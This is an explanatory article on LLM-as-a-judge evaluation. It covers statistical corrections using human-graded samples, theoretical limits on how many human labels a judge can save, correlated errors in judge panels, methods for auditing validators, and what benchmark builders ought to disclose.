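| o3 misjudges an answer in the final scoring | nobody, except in the sample that people also graded |

People checked 150 answers in that sample, equivalent to less than 0.4% of the roughly 41,000 answers o3 graded for the ranking (31 models on 1,329 tasks). Any bias towards o1 or GPT-4o would therefore be hardest to detect in the final scoring.

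## What outside evidence can check the models' judgments?

More verdicts from the same judge can't show whether it is biased. If a judge usually prefers the longer of two answers, either the longer answers are better or the judge favours length, and its choices look the same in both cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this holds for pairwise comparisons, however many the judge makes. In 48 real datasets, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold did not help separate quality from bias. A few labels from a trusted source can test for the bias.

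### Correcting the judge with a small human-graded sample

Prediction-powered inference uses trusted labels to estimate the judge's average error and then removes that error from the overall score. Suppose a model answers 1,100 tasks, the judge grades all the answers, and people also grade 100 of them, picked at random. The judge passes 62% of the 1,000 answers that people don't see. Of the 100 in the sample, the judge passes 60 and people pass 55. The judge is five points too generous on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is

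62% + (55% − 60%) = 57%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. Let p be the judge's pass rate on the n answers that only it grades, d the share of the m sampled answers on which the judge and people disagree, and g the gap between their pass rates. Then

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m,

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The totals of 55 and 60 don't determine d. The judge may have wrongly passed five answers and made no other mistakes, or it may have wrongly passed 20 and wrongly failed 15.

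| Disagreements among the 100 answers | Margin from the human sample alone | Margin after correction | Margin after weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±9.8 points | ±5.2 | ±5.0 |
| 15 | ±9.8 | ±8.1 | ±7.3 |
| 35 | ±9.8 | ±11.9 | ±9.4 |

With 35 disagreements, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and reporting the human estimate of 55%. The weighted version avoids this by averaging the two estimates, giving the corrected one less weight when the judge is less informative. With 15 disagreements, the best weight for the corrected estimate is about 0.64, which gives 0.64 × 57% + 0.36 × 55% = 56.3%.

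An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, starts from the judge's two error rates. If 10 of the 15 disagreements are wrong passes and five are wrong fails, the judge passes 50 of the 55 good answers and fails 35 of the 45 bad ones. The estimate is then

(0.62 + 35/45 − 1) / (50/55 + 35/45 − 1) = 57.9%,

with a margin of about 11 points, which is wider than for the human sample alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that its correction beats human-only grading only for some combinations of judge accuracy and pass rate.

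All these calculations depend on how the builder picks the sample. If people checked only answers that the judge had failed, they could find wrong fails but never wrong passes. In the example with 15 disagreements, they would overturn five of 40 fails, or 12.5%. A builder who added that 12.5% to 62% would report 74.5%.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform, as long as the builder knows each answer's chance of selection and accounts for it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of task where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Most such methods fix the sampling plan in advance, but according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), recent extensions let the builder use earlier results to choose which answers to label next.

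The corrected score also reflects the human graders' standard. If they apply the checklist, the correction removes the judge's mistakes but leaves the checklist's errors in place. If they grade without it, as in TRUEBench's comparison with people, the correction also accounts for missing and unnecessary criteria, but it introduces the graders' oversights, such as not counting characters.

TRUEBench's 150 human-graded answers are too few to confirm that o1 leads its ranking. There are only 30 answers for each of five models. Even if the judge and the human graders disagreed on only 15% of them, each pass rate corrected with the human grades would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than o1's 9.6-point lead.

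### Why the judge can save so few human labels

A ranking needs a separate correction for each model, because a judge may be too generous to one and too harsh to another. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a judge labels yes-or-no questions and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. The better models are also right on some questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as errors. It therefore ranks the models in reverse order.

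Their main result limits how much human labelling a judge can save. Let b be the evaluated model's true pass rate, a the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right, and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best correction makes m human labels worth at most

m / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b. So if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, a builder still needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge.

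Suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it fails all 10 bad answers and its 10 mistakes are good answers that it also fails. Every pass is then correct, but only half of the 20 fails are.

Without the judge, the variance of one verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the variance is zero for the 80 passed answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 20 failed ones, which averages 0.05. One human label with the judge is therefore as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. If the judge and the model are both right 99% of the time, the figure is 1.98. It approaches 2 as accuracy rises but never reaches it, because the judge still fails one good answer for every bad one.

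A judge that passes everything is also correct on 90 of the 100 answers, but it is less useful because its verdicts don't help identify the bad ones.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction. It then holds a and b fixed and varies the share of bad answers that the judge catches. The correlation is highest when the judge catches either all of them, where ρ² is at most 1/2, or none, where ρ² is at most 1/9.

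The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a uniform random sample, and a method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the tasks. It also assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, which is the most restrictive assumption for checklists. Checking whether a report has 1,200 characters is easier than writing a good report of that length, so a judge may be right about 85% of answers from a model that passes only 57% of tasks. For such judges, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, it can make each human label worth at most 2/ε labels. A judge that makes a third as many mistakes as the model could therefore make each human label worth up to six.

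The actual savings can be far smaller than these limits. In the example with 15 disagreements, each human label is worth at most 1.95 labels, even though the judge is much more accurate than the model. TRUEBench's judge had a kappa of 0.47 with people. If the judge and the people passed the same share of answers, kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts, and each human label would be worth at most 1/(1 − 0.47²) = 1.28 labels.

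Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor was below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each option instead of a single choice raised the factor a little, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged models of about its own level or better.

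Some later methods avoid the theorem's assumptions. Sampling more of the tasks where the judge is unreliable drops the assumption of uniform sampling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of tasks. Such methods could in principle save more than half the labels, but Dorner and colleagues got discouraging results when they grouped MMLU tasks by its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When Claude judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six.

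### Which check catches which error

A corrected average doesn't show which criterion is faulty or which defects the validator missed. Other checks can help find these, but each misses certain kinds of problems.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validators or judges from different developers | habits of one company's models | errors common to all models |
| A panel of judges | random errors and the habits of single judges | errors that most of the panel shares |
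| Criteria tested by code | miscounts and overlooked words | a wrong limit in the criterion itself |
| Planted defects | kinds of defect that the validator overlooks | kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Review by people who haven't seen the validator's report | defects that the validator missed | defects that also escape the reviewers |

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges from four developers. Three preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, so a mixed panel could partly cancel these preferences. A mixed panel can't correct the bias toward style in the same way, because style swayed all five judges. For the group as a whole, this bias was also stronger than the preference for length. The judges were choosing between whole answers, so the effects on yes-or-no criteria may be smaller.

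Panels add less than their size suggests. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Benchmark builders who save money by asking people to settle only the cases on which judges disagree would miss all 51 errors.

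Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found much the same with a larger panel. On three sets of questions about whether one text follows from or fits with another, 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Replacing at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges raised the study's measure of panel diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed were among the six most accurate, but their judgments largely duplicated one another. However, choosing panels this way requires human labels, and judging short texts differs from applying a checklist.

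The gain is larger for criteria that code can test. In the VifBench experiment, GPT-4.1 made 130 errors when it checked each constraint separately, and 41 when code was added to those checks. A program that counts characters doesn't share a language model's difficulty with counting, so its mistakes should seldom coincide with a judge's. But if the criterion sets a limit of 1,000 characters and the instruction sets 1,200, the program will still enforce the wrong limit.

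A builder can measure a validator's recall by planting defects in sound checklists. Recall is hard to measure otherwise because nobody knows how many natural defects there are. Suppose the builder plants 50 defects, for example by deleting the criterion about letters from the abbreviation task, and the validator finds 40. Its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If it also finds 24 natural defects that people confirm, and natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 24/0.8 = 30 natural defects, of which about six remain undetected. Planted defects are probably easier to find, so the true total is likely higher. The builder should also include untouched checklists to count false alarms.

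ComplexConstraints already uses this method on a small scale in its flip test, where the author edits an answer so that the correct verdict changes. Larger tests of judges show that results depend heavily on which defects the researchers plant. In *Judging the Judges*, the judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. On VifBench, GPT-4.1 passed 81% of the violating outputs when asked for a single verdict. A good result on obvious omissions therefore doesn't show that a judge will notice a subtle violation. Neither TRUEBench nor ComplexConstraints reports how many planted defects in finished checklists its validation process would find.

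Blind review provides a second estimate of how many defects remain unfound. Suppose a validator finds 40 real defects, reviewers who haven't seen its report find 50, and 25 are on both lists. The validator found 25 of the reviewers' 50, so its recall is about 50%, and the total is about 40/0.5 = 80. Together they found 65 (40 + 50 − 25), so about 15 remain unfound. If the validator and reviewers tend to miss the same defects, the true total is higher. Reviewers who read the report first would confirm many of its findings, which would increase the overlap and make the validator's recall look better than it is.

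Fixes that benchmark maintainers make independently can also check the models' judgments, as in the audit of Terminal-Bench 2. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit also worked blind at first, but they saw only tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so their review couldn't reveal what the filter had missed.

### People disagree too

All of these checks rely on human verdicts somewhere, and people often disagree. Treating a model judge's disagreement with a human verdict as an error is generally fair for a character limit, because anyone can count again. It is less clearly fair for a criterion such as whether a questionnaire is "helpful", where several verdicts may be reasonable.

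Suppose 70% of people call a questionnaire helpful. A test against majority verdicts will count a model judge as correct if it labels the questionnaire helpful. That judge will also agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, but its verdict doesn't show that 30% of them disagree.

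Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing judges with the full spread of human answers. They measure the squared distance between the panel's share of votes for each answer and the human share, then calculate how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average. In the questionnaire, where 70% of people say yes, a panel that unanimously says yes has a squared distance of (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. The average for m random people is (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²)/m = 0.42/m, so the panel is equivalent to 0.42/0.18 = 2.3 people, however many judges it has. In the real data, all 32 judges together were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people. Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain the judges' poor results, because even a large panel reproduced the range of human opinion no better than a handful of people would.

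Disagreement among human graders makes human-corrected scores less certain. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. The margins of error given earlier account for the random choice of answers but not the choice of graders. If a second group passed 60 of the 100 sampled answers instead of 55, the corrected pass rate would be 62% instead of 57%. Benchmark builders can measure this variation by having several people grade some of the same answers and publishing each person's verdicts.

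Human labels aren't always a sound standard either. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose verdicts have to be corrected against better ones. A builder has to decide whose judgment the benchmark should reflect before using anyone's verdicts to correct a judge. For office tasks, that might be the people who would use the work.

### What a benchmark should disclose

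Readers can check few of these matters from a ranking alone. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. Several apply directly to revising checklists: how the builders chose and validated the criteria, which models and prompts they tried, whether the criteria changed after the trials, and what made them stop.

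The questions about trials and stopping matter because a judge's builder can get good agreement with people by luck. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts for a judge on the same 100 answers, and each prompt's true agreement with people is 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 87% on average. A report that gives only this result will overstate the judge's agreement with people. Testing the chosen prompt on answers that weren't used to select it would give a fair estimate.

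The cards need more detail to cover a validator. They include a question about whether the criteria changed, but not about how many changed or in which direction, and they have no separate questions about a model that reviews the criteria. The table lists what a reader would need to assess such a review and what the TRUEBench paper provides.

| Information | What a reader could learn from it | Does TRUEBench provide it? |
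|---|---|---|
| Which model had which role | where self-preference or shared errors could arise | yes |
| How many criteria people added, removed or reworded, and why | which defects were common, and whether the revision made the test stricter | no |
| How many of the validator's flags people rejected | the validator's precision | no |
| The stopping rule and the number of rounds | whether the revision ended for a good reason | the rule, but not the number |
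| Scores before and after the revision | whether it favoured the models whose answers people had read | no |

The annotators' decisions would supply most of the missing figures, so recording them would have cost little.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the documentation of 26 benchmarks to compile 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for every precaution that reduces it. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

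All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the benchmark stays useful. But the scores are based on experts' estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions (kappa = 0.53).

One BenchRisk precaution conflicts with full disclosure. BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.9 to the risk that developers build a benchmark's judge into their own systems, and awards 0.7 points to a benchmark that keeps its judge or answer key private. *LLJ Cards* asks builders to publish the judge's version and full prompt so that others can repeat the evaluation. McGregor and colleagues accept that such precautions can make a benchmark less useful for research.

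A builder could publish the judge but keep a set of human-graded tasks private. If a developer had selected answers because the judge would pass them, the judge's pass rate on the private tasks would exceed the human graders' pass rate by more for that developer's model than for other models. An independent reviewer could run this comparison without releasing the tasks.
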